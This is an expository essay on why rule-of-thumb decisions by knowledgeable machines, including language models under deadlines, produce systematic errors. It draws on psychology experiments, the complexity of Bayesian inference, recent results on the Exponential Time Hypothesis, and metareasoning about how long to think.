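# Systematic errors of rule-of-thumb decisions in machines with large knowledge stores

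## Heuristics, systematic error and the question of trust

A heuristic, also called a rule of thumb or shortcut, is a decision rule that ignores some of the available information, or skips some of the reasoning, to save time or effort. People use heuristics constantly, and so do machines, including those with far more knowledge than any person has. Some of the resulting errors are systematic, meaning they lean in one direction, so anyone who understands the rule can predict them. Psychologists have studied such errors in people since the 1970s. Computer scientists now find similar ones in language models, and the findings bear on whether people should trust these systems to make important decisions quickly.

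Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) give a small example in *Late but Valuable*. They simulated a laboratory that draws optical fibre, in which a large language model (a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to generate text) decides after a quality measurement whether to accept or reject a sample. The next step starts at a fixed time, and if the model has not answered by then, the system rejects the sample as a preset fallback. In one instance the sample was good with a probability of about 0.9998, so the right decision was to accept it. The model rejected it when answering at once. It chose to accept when it reasoned first, but its answer came after the 2.1-second limit, so the fallback ran and the laboratory still lost a good sample. With a limit of 60 seconds, the model reasoned in a fresh run and accepted the sample in time.

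Both answers came from the same network and the same measurement, so the quick answer was not missing any information. They differed in how much work the model did between the evidence and the decision.

### What a machine knows and what it works out

A knowledge store is everything a system can draw on when it makes a decision. Inference is the computation that derives a conclusion, or a probability, from the store and any new evidence. A system can hold both a fact and the rule that would make that fact useful, yet not have combined them by the time it must act.

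This is easiest to see in an expert system, a program that reasons from facts and rules that people have written down. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe one such system, Cyc. Cyc stores explicit statements, and its inference engine derives conclusions from them. For example, if countries have borders and Andorra is a country, then Andorra has borders. Most statements in a store like this hold only by default. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must have an exception, or infinitely many people would already have been born.

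The design is attractive because a person can inspect every step of a long argument and see where each piece of knowledge came from. But once the logical language can express whatever English can, the engine runs "much too slowly", so designers usually settle for a faster, less expressive logic. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc avoids this problem and reasons in a very expressive logic in real time. An engine that has to answer before it has followed every chain of rules must leave some chains out, and the policy for choosing which ones is a heuristic.

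A language model's knowledge store is what the network absorbed in training, spread over a vast number of numerical settings rather than held as a list of statements, and its inference is the running of the network. Many current models can either answer at once, in fast mode, or write out intermediate reasoning first, in thinking mode. In the thinking mode that Barazandeh and colleagues used, the model sets the amount of reasoning, so some questions get almost none. Fast mode counts as a heuristic because it skips inference that the same system could carry out, although nobody designed the shortcut or can write it down as a rule.

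In 2023 Lenat and Marcus compared language models to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thought, and Cyc to "System 2", his term for slow, deliberate thought. Thinking modes have since blurred that contrast, because a setting can now switch the same model between the two.

### Exact algorithms, guaranteed approximations and mistakes

An exact algorithm always returns the right answer to the problem as posed if it has time to finish, and the fibre task has one. The simulated process has 42 possible hidden states, all equally likely at first. For each state, a program computes how probable the observed measurements would be. It then scales the 42 results so that they sum to one, and adds up the shares of the states where the sample is good to get *p*, the probability of a good sample. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses one,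 and rejecting earns nothing, so the expected score for accepting is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Here that is about 0.9996, before a tiny deduction that applies to both actions. The calculation needs no language model. It works because the researchers specified every state and every payoff themselves, which nobody can do for a real factory.

Often no practical exact method exists. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) lists some standard cases from computing. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, rely on heuristics when they analyse code. Computer scientists also believe that no efficient method solves every case of integer programming, the search for the best whole-number solution under a set of constraints. Valiant considers it principled to use a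 heuristic when its users can define precisely what they want and have some reason to think they cannot always get it.

An approximation with a guarantee falls between an exact algorithm and a heuristic. It gives up exactness but limits how wrong the answer can be. Valiant proposes reasoning of this kind for language models. If each learned rule is 90 percent accurate, a conclusion that chains them might carry a guarantee of, say, 80 percent, as long as new cases resemble the training cases. With two rules, the worst case is that their failures never coincide, which leaves 100 − 10 − 10 = 80 percent. By the same calculation, a chain of ten such rules guarantees nothing. A heuristic may well be right more than 80 percent of the time, but it comes with no such guarantee, so its users have no proven limit on how badly it will do on a new kind of case.

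A heuristic can give a wrong answer while running as intended, so fixing the error means replacing the rule or restoring some of the work it skips. With a plain mistake, such as a technician typing the wrong measurement into a database or a programmer swapping a plus for a minus, the procedure has not run as intended, and correcting the slip removes the error.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

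Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100. One estimator always answers 110, and another answers 90 or 110 with equal chance. Every answer from either is off by 10, so the two are equally accurate for a single use. Averaging several answers reduces only the second estimator's error. Its mean is off by 3.75 on average after four answers and typically by less than 1 after a hundred, while the first estimator's mean is still off by 10.

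The steady estimator has a systematic error, or bias: it leans the same way each time, and averaging does not help. The scattered estimator has a random error, or variance. Hertwig and Pachur (2015), in *Heuristics, History of*, give the usual decomposition of prediction error:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part of the error that no estimator could have predicted. On this squared scale both estimators start at 100, the steady one entirely from bias and the scattered one entirely from variance. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n* and doesn't change the bias. This reduction in variance depends on the answers being independent. Asking the same language model the same question a hundred times averages out the differences between its answers but preserves whatever they have in common.

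Systematic error is not always the worse of the two. Someone who knows that the steady estimator runs 10 too high can subtract 10 and get a perfect answer from a single use, which is impossible with the scattered one. A bias is dangerous when nobody knows about it, especially when a machine uses one rule for thousands of decisions. Barazandeh and colleagues found such a bias in 1,200 simulated decisions with a third option, continuing to work on the sample. About 70 percent of the fast mode's avoidable loss came from asking to continue when it should have accepted.

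Psychologists also use "bias" for any departure from the rules of logic or probability, and Hertwig and Pachur warn against confusing this with the statistical term. The two kinds of bias often coincide, but a departure from a rule is an error about the world only if the rule fits the problem. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether it does.

### Where the ideas come from

"Heuristic" comes from a Greek verb meaning to find out or discover. Hertwig and Pachur trace the modern idea to the failure of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's seventeenth-century hope for an algorithm that would solve any conceivable problem. Methods that try every combination soon face far too many, so later scholars looked for ways to reach a solution without searching everything.

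Mid-twentieth-century economics still assumed a decision-maker who knows the options, ranks all outcomes consistently and can compute the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this figure with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He argued that a limit on calculation constrains choice just as a limit on an animal's running speed does. His main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and look for an option that secures a satisfactory one. A person selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. He did not claim that such shortcuts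 were the best available.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, examined the errors that heuristics cause. They thought heuristics "quite useful" in general and compared them to the way people judge distance. People take a sharply visible object to be near, which is usually right, but they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. They argued that judgments of probability go wrong in equally predictable ways.

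One of these concerns the base rate, which is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. Tversky and Kahneman showed people short personality sketches of individuals supposedly drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or about 5.4, times as high with 70 engineers as with 30. The participants gave essentially the same answers in both conditions. They judged by resemblance to a stereotype, a heuristic that Tversky and Kahneman named representativeness. People used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, so they knew how to use it but disregarded it when given even an uninformative description.

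Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant starting number on an estimate. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 after the wheel showed 10, and 45 after it showed 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not weaken the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation, which is closer to the situation of a machine with a deadline. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, where the first few products are smaller, and their median was 512.

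The conjunction fallacy is the judgment that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. This is impossible, because whenever both are true, each one is true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85 percent. Practising physicians who ranked a patient's likely symptoms made the same error 91 percent of the time on average, so their expertise did little to prevent it. Tversky and Kahneman used "heuristic" for strategies "whether deliberate or not", so the term also fits the unplanned shortcuts of a neural network.

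The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed much of this. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) argued that preferring the longer description is no fallacy if readers take "probable" to mean plausible, as it can in ordinary English, or take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. He also thought that labels such as representativeness explain too little, because they don't specify when and how the heuristics work, and too much, because one or another of them fits almost any result after the fact. For example, researchers can invoke representativeness when people neglect base rates and anchoring when people rely on them too heavily. When experimenters ask for frequencies instead of the probability of a single event, the share of people who commit the Linda error drops from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less.

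Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, had answered Gigerenzer's earlier criticisms by noting that judgments of frequency also show large systematic biases. Gigerenzer replied that he had never denied this, and that the task was to explain when the errors appear and when they vanish. His point about wording probably explains much of the Linda result. It explains less of the physicians' errors, because 60 of the 62 who answered a question about their interpretation said they had read each symptom as one among possibly several, which rules out an innocent misreading. It does not explain the multiplication estimates, where there is one right answer and both groups fell far short of it.

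The dispute continued beyond the Linda problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, made the bolder claim that a mind with biases can handle uncertainty better than one without them. Gigerenzer (2018) objected that behavioural economists had come to treat departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind when the fault might lie in the theory. The practical lesson for anyone testing machines is to check the standard of correctness before counting errors, because many real decisions lack the clear standard that the fibre simulation has.

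### The argument to be tested

The case against trusting a knowledgeable machine with fast decisions of large consequence has four premises:

1. A knowledgeable system that must decide before a deadline has to use heuristics.
2. Heuristics produce systematic errors.
3. Nobody catches these errors before the decision takes effect.
4. Where the possible harm is large and irreversible, a system with uncaught systematic errors should not decide alone.

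If all four premises hold, such a system should not make decisions of that kind unchecked. But each is open to challenge. "Has to" is a strong phrase, since a short exact calculation would have settled the fibre case. Errors that lean in one direction may still be small, and a lean of 10 in 100 may be harmless in one setting and ruinous in another. Whether anyone catches an error depends as much on the arrangements around the machine as on the machine itself. The fallback in the fibre laboratory, for example, wastes good samples but never lets a bad one through. The premise about harm is a value judgment, and it also requires comparing the machine with whoever or whatever would decide instead. The physicians relied on shortcuts too, and rejecting every sample without looking at it is itself a crude rule of thumb.

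## Why knowing more does not remove the need for shortcuts

The first premise is that a knowledgeable system that must decide before a deadline needs heuristics. One reason is that each added yes-or-no proposition doubles the number of possible combinations of true and false, so *n* propositions allow 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second needs about a second for 30 propositions, but more than 36 years for 60.

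More knowledge can reduce or increase the number of combinations. Learning whether an open proposition is true halves the combinations that remain, which is why a blood test can make a diagnosis easy, but learning of a new possibility doubles them. A medical program that covers six diseases has 64 combinations of diseases to consider in a patient, while one that covers 600 has about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied this arithmetic to checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent, meaning that all of them could be true together. A truth table tests this by listing every combination of truth values, and the beliefs are consistent if they are all true on at least one line. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after running for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age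 of the universe, it would not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. Everyone holds far more than 138 beliefs, so a theory of rationality cannot reasonably require people to check them all this way.

Cherniak's example rules out only the crude method of building a truth table. A program that notices two beliefs contradicting each other can stop without building one. Supporting the premise requires results that apply to every possible method, and computer scientists have some for reasoning with probabilities.

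### Why probabilities are hard to compute

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. The variables whose arrows lead into a given variable are its parents, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In a medical network, arrows might run from diseases to symptoms. Inference means computing the probability of one variable from the observed values of others, such as the probability of pneumonia given a fever and a cough.

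Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this task is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed the question among the problems AI has not solved, in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

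Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), show why computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is hard by turning a puzzle into a network. Their example has four variables, each with the value a, b or c, and four rules about which pairs of values may go together. Each variable takes its three values with equal probability. Each rule has a true-or-false node, and a chain of further nodes ends in one that is true only if all the rules hold. Three of the 81 combinations obey every rule, so the last node is true with probability 3/81, or 1/27. If the puzzle had no solution, the probability would be zero. A fast method for computing such probabilities would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind and count its solutions.

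Settling for an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty. Someone who always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller fixed margin is also NP-hard. To see why, add an alarm to the puzzle network that goes off if the last node is true or if a one-in-a-million fault occurs. Now suppose it has gone off. The last node is then true with a probability of about 0.99997. If the puzzle had no solution, the fault would be the only possible cause, and the probability would be 0. Even a rough estimate can tell 0.99997 from 0, so it would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. (Larger puzzles need a rarer fault.)

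These results concern the worst case. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) explain in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* that if P and NP differ, every inference algorithm takes more than polynomial time on some networks. Those networks may be rare. The theorems also concern how running time grows as networks get larger, so they don't establish how long inference will take on a particular network of 50 variables.

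Many networks allow fast exact calculation. The standard method, the junction-tree algorithm, groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree and passes results from one cluster to the next. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster but only linearly with the size of the network. Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the best possible arrangement. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the clusters' tables have at most about two million entries in total, while a table of every combination of values would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, engineers know this and try to give each variable only a few parents. If the network then leaves out dependencies that exist in the world, the engineers have taken a shortcut before the system faces a deadline.

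### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Low treewidth is enough for fast exact inference. Kwisthout and colleagues argued that it is also necessary, because no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a set, where a typical clause is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a fixed number above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because a running time can grow faster than every polynomial and still grow more slowly than 2^(*cn*).

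In October 2026, AI systems found algorithms in exactly this gap. OpenAI announced one on 26 October, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

where the O hides a constant. The exponent is *n* divided by a factor that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. For large enough *n* it falls below *cn*, whatever the value of *c*, so ETH is false.

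*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the algorithm with three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but one cannot find this number by counting for each rule separately and multiplying, because the rules share switch 2. The algorithm therefore adds an imaginary dial, *T*. At *T* = 0 the second rule uses switch 2 as normal, at *T* = 1 it uses switch 3 instead, and in between it uses a blend. At *T* = 1 the rules have no switch in common, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The total follows the line 5 − 2*T*, so its value and slope at *T* = 1 give the true count, 5, at *T* = 0. In larger puzzles the line becomes a curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from a limited number of dial positions where the puzzle nearly splits into small pieces.

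The new algorithms cover counting, which probabilistic inference needs. Computing a probability in a Bayesian network amounts to a weighted count of combinations of its variables' values. If each variable has few values and few parents, the network is easy to translate into a formula that the algorithms can handle. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the counting version of ETH has been refuted too.

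The algorithms are useless at practical sizes, however. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared the proved running time of Anthropic's algorithm with that of the best earlier methods. On formulas with as many clauses as variables, the new algorithm is faster only from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still more than the number of atoms. Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm built on the same grid design can be faster on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants will not close the gap.

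The refutation of ETH matters more for theory. Kwisthout and colleagues showed that fast inference on networks of high treewidth would make ETH false. Now that ETH is false, their argument gives no reason to think such inference either possible or impossible. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They considered any class of networks of yes-or-no variables whose treewidth grows without limit, and proved that for some choices of the probabilities, inference time must grow faster than any power of the treewidth. Their proof assumes that circuits of polynomial size cannot solve every problem in NP, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It also used a hypothesis about graphs that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy later proved. Only the sharper versions of the theorem relied on ETH.

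Theorists are now looking for replacements for ETH. Brunner and colleagues recommend a hypothesis from 1990 that rules out running times such as 2^(*n*^0.99) for 3-SAT. The new algorithms are consistent with it, since their exponents grow faster than *n*^0.99. Many older lower bounds survive under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers others by assuming that no algorithm for finding *k* points in a graph that are all connected to one another can keep the exponent on the graph's size fixed as *k* grows. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) proves that inference, when measured by the number of variables, is complete for a probabilistic counterpart of the class this search problem belongs to. A network with few variables can therefore still be hard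 if each variable has many possible values.

Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reported in late November that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result means that some sums of exponentially many simple terms cannot be computed with only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Exact inference computes sums of this kind, and the junction-tree algorithm does so by adding and multiplying table entries. No method limited to such arithmetic can therefore be efficient on every network, and this conclusion no longer depends on an unproved assumption. A method that exploits the particular numbers in the tables might still avoid this limit.

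### Finding what is relevant

The results so far assume that someone has already picked out the variables that matter. Picking them out also takes work, and it takes more as the store grows. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb, and the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it and explodes. The robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out what would follow from pulling it. The second robot deduces the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers teach the third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while it is still sorting them,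 having classed thousands as irrelevant.

Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name they took from a narrower puzzle in logic about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. A programmer could save Dennett's first robot by adding the rule that whatever stands on a moving object moves with it. But the rule fails if a chain fastens the bomb to the wall, and if the programmer adds a list of exceptions, the robot has to decide which ones to check.

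Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that general reasoning cannot avoid this problem. Any belief may be relevant to any other, so a fact about plants might matter to a question in astronomy if someone finds the connection. How well a conclusion is supported can also depend on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity. A system that fully accounted for both would have to consult its entire store for every decision. Even checking facts two at a time takes a lot of computation, since a million facts form about 500 billion pairs.

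The natural reply is that people get by with heuristics. Fodor objected in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that choosing the right heuristic for the occasion can itself depend on everything one knows. This is a serious objection to any theory in which people reliably find the right heuristic. It has less force against a system that uses a heuristic that is usually good enough but sometimes overlooks a relevant fact, and the first premise requires only such a system.

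### When learned rules slow a system down

Learning might seem to be the remedy, since a system can store the result of a long inference and reuse it. In the 1980s, researchers built problem solvers that learned in this way and found that the new rules could make them slower. They called this the utility problem. Steven Minton studied it in PRODIGY, a planning program that analysed solved problems to produce rules for guiding later searches. A rule costs time even when it turns out not to apply, because the program has to test whether its conditions match the situation. In work published in 1990, Minton expressed the value of a rule as

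utility = (average savings × application frequency) − average match cost

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies once in 50 occasions, and takes 5 milliseconds to test. Its utility is 200/50 − 5 = −1 millisecond, so a program with a thousand such rules loses an average of one second per occasion. PRODIGY estimated these quantities from experience and discarded rules that took more time to test than they saved. This helped, but it meant discarding correct knowledge.

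In 1990, Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described a problem in Soar, a program that stores the result of each solved subproblem as a new rule. The rules reduced the number of steps Soar took, but some took so long to match that the total running time rose. For example, if a rule about routes through a grid where each point has four neighbours specifies only a chain of six connected points after the start, the program may have to examine 4⁶, or 4,096, chains. For a chain of 12, it may have to examine nearly 17 million. Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting the language of the rules so that each condition could match in only one way. Matching time then grows in proportion to the number of conditions, but each rule covers fewer situations, so the system needs more rules.

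Better engineering has since eased the problem. In 1995 Robert Doorenbos showed that improved matching algorithms could keep systems fast after they had learned 100,000 rules. The utility problem therefore supports the premise less strongly than the hardness results, which hold for every algorithm. It does show that additional knowledge takes computing time even when all of it is true.

### Typical cases, indexes and trained networks

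The most obvious reason to doubt that the hardness results matter is that real problems are rarely worst cases. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow asks what P = NP would let anyone do, besides break codes, that they cannot already do by other means. The main practical method for problems like 3-SAT is conflict-driven clause learning, which tries values and, when it reaches a contradiction, records a clause that rules out the cause. Fortnow predicts that no version of the ETH-refuting algorithm will ever beat this method in practice.

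Clause learning gives an exact answer whenever it finishes. Its heuristics only decide where to search next, so a poor choice slows the search without making the answer less accurate. But nobody can reliably tell in advance how long a new problem will take. A system with a two-second limit still needs a rule for what to do when the search has not finished, and that rule cannot use results the search had not yet reached.

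Typical cases can also be hard. In *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, Gao (2012) studied random networks with a layer of diseases and a layer of symptoms. If each symptom has three possible causes, Gao's formula gives a critical ratio of about 0.63 symptoms per disease. Above that ratio, treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of diseases, so the junction-tree method takes exponential time. QMR-DT, a real medical network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms, has a ratio of nearly seven, and Gao notes that exact inference in it is generally intractable.

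Real networks are not random, though, and Gao concluded that purely random ones make poor tests for these algorithms. The difficulty can also vary from patient to patient. David Heckerman's Quickscore algorithm (1989), designed for networks like QMR-DT, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of symptoms the patient is known to have. It can quickly compute exact answers for a patient with a few known symptoms, but a patient with dozens may need an approximation. So the objection holds for many individual decisions, but not for a system that has to answer whatever question arises.

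Indexing is a good answer to part of the relevance problem. A program can find one entry among a billion sorted ones in about 30 comparisons, so a large store need not be slow to search, but the program must first identify which entries it needs. A doctor who looks up the antipsychotic drug clozapine will find its entry at once, but the patient's records may mention elsewhere that he has just given up smoking. Smoking speeds up the body's removal of clozapine, so the level in his blood can rise after he stops. An index can link the two facts if someone anticipated the connection. If nobody did, the index is itself a heuristic, because it determines which parts of the store the system will ignore.

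The most important objection today is that trained neural networks seem to avoid the work of both matching and search. A network runs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of output, however much it learned in training, instead of searching through its store fact by fact. Training a network to give answers directly, so that it need not repeat the inference for each case, is called amortised inference.

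Complexity theory covers this possibility. Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish an ordinary algorithm, which works for inputs of every length, from a family of circuits with a separate circuit for each length. Each circuit may contain any advice that depends only on the input's length. A trained network that runs for a fixed number of steps is a circuit of this kind, and the results of its training are the advice. Their assumption about NP and circuits implies that no family of polynomial size can do exact inference on every input. The argument with the alarm extends this to estimates with a guaranteed error below 0.5. This limit holds for any advice, so no amount of training can remove it.

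Even a network trained on a single, unchanging store may not master it, because a fixed store can contain hard questions. For example, a Bayesian network could have 100 true-or-false variables and a switch for each of the roughly 1.3 million possible three-variable clauses about them. The store never changes, but the evidence determines which switches are on, and each pattern of switches defines a different 3-SAT puzzle. Training could cover only a tiny fraction of these puzzles.

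A trained network therefore gains speed by giving up the guarantee of a correct answer. It may be right almost every time on cases like those in its training data, and its errors depend on what the training favoured. Its direct answer is still a heuristic, so the objection does not refute the premise. Writing out intermediate reasoning restores some of the skipped inference, but the system then has to decide how long to continue.

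The premise is still too strong. It holds for a system that must answer open-ended questions from a large store, because no known method can guarantee an exact answer to all of them in time, but it doesn't cover every decision such a system makes. The fibre-drawing task had a quick exact solution, so it didn't require a shortcut. The language model used one because that is how its fast mode works.

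## When a rule of thumb is the best available decision

A heuristic can be necessary without being good, but defenders of heuristics give two reasons why one can be good. First, thinking takes time, so a rough answer now may be worth more than an exact answer later. Second, a rule that ignores some of the information sometimes predicts more accurately than a method that uses all of it, even when time to think is unlimited.

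### Four standards of rationality

Simon wanted to replace the standard of perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that no machine can do this outside trivial environments, because computing which action to take requires time. They compare perfect rationality with three other standards.

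A system with calculative rationality eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end has this property, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move, so it would lose a tournament game on time.

A system with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision, taking into account the time the computation uses. The statistician I. J. Good described this ideal in 1971 as "type II" rationality, in contrast to the "type I" rationality of an agent whose computation takes no time.

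A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that a given machine can run does better overall in a given environment. Such a program may still make many individual choices that a perfectly rational agent would reject.

Eric Horvitz reached similar ideas while working on medical expert systems. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) split the value of running a program into the benefit of better information about the patient and the drawbacks of getting it, such as a delay in treatment. When delay is harmful, a heuristic of uncertain quality can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

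### What another second of thought is worth

The value of computation measures whether further thought is worthwhile:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − expected value of the best action now − cost of thinking

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states that a system should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value.

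Suppose a system can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to yield +10 or −12. The risky action is worth −1 on average, so a system that knows only these odds should take the safe action. If it could first learn how the risk would turn out, it would take the risk only in the good half of cases, for an average of 5. If each second of delay reduces the payoff by 1, a three-second analysis leaves a net gain of 2, a five-second analysis leaves nothing, and a seven-second analysis loses 2. A system whose only analysis takes seven seconds does better by always declining the risk, even though it misses every good outcome.

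A rough check can also beat a thorough one. Suppose the full analysis takes four seconds and yields a net gain of 1 per decision, while a one-second check is right 80 percent of the time. In 100 decisions, half of them good risks, a system that follows the check takes 40 good risks and 10 bad ones. It gains 10 on each good risk and loses 12 on each bad one, for a total of 280, or 2.8 per decision. Subtracting 1 for the delay leaves 1.8, compared with 1 for the full analysis.

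Thinking has no value unless it can change the decision. Here the risk is worth taking only if the chance of a good outcome is above 12/22, or about 54.5 percent. A single check that is right 54 percent of the time cannot raise the chance that far, so on its own it has no value, even if it takes no time or effort. But two independent checks of this kind that agree raise the chance to about 58 percent, which is enough to justify the risk.

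A system that looks only one computation ahead when deciding whether to keep computing will sometimes stop too early. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever one more computation looks worthwhile on its own, the ideal policy would also continue, so the system never computes for too long. The errors of this simple rule are therefore systematic, because they all go in the same direction.

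Hay and colleagues also proved a general form of the five-second limit. Under the ideal policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility given up to run one computation. In a single run, the ideal policy may continue long past this limit if the evidence stays evenly balanced, because stopping would not recover the time already spent.

In practice an answer often improves gradually. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, modelled a program whose answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*) after *t* seconds, so that it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. If delay costs *c* per second, the program should stop when another instant of thought gains exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

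*t* = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the ideal time is 9.16 seconds, and the answer has 60 percent of the value of a complete one. When the penalty for delay, *c*, doubles to 0.08, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds and the answer has only 20 percent of the full value. When *c* is 0.1 or more, the program should act at once. The ideal time can therefore change sharply with urgency, and a time limit that suits routine patients may be far too long for an emergency.

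### The cost of deciding how long to think

These calculations assume that someone already knows how much an analysis will help and how long it will take. A real system has to estimate both, and estimating takes time too. For example, a chess program might need to know how likely examining a line of play is to change its choice of move. Working that out properly can take longer than examining the line.

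*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises the general objection to metalevel rationality that each added level of reasoning about resource use takes more resources. *Defeasible Decisions* calls the difficulty "Hamlet's problem". To stop reasoning at the ideal moment, an agent has to reason about when to stop, and then about when to stop doing that, and so on without end.

The regress rules out a perfect solution, but a useful one is still possible. In Horvitz and Breese's model, applying the formula takes a hundredth of a second, negligible next to nine seconds of thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a good reasoner will often do worse with perfect control over its own thinking than with none, because without that control it would have reached the same answer with less computation. Partial control can still be better than either. *Defeasible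 Decisions* recommends accepting a less than ideal rule at the highest level, which means that a heuristic ultimately controls the system's thinking.

### Judging programs instead of single decisions

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing programs. For any one chess position, some program gives the best move instantly because it contains only that move, but it would be useless in the next game. A program for tournament play has to handle all the positions that arise, so a shortcut is justified if it improves the program's average result over them. The designer can do the lengthy comparison of programs beforehand, so the program does not have to check during a game whether each shortcut is justified.

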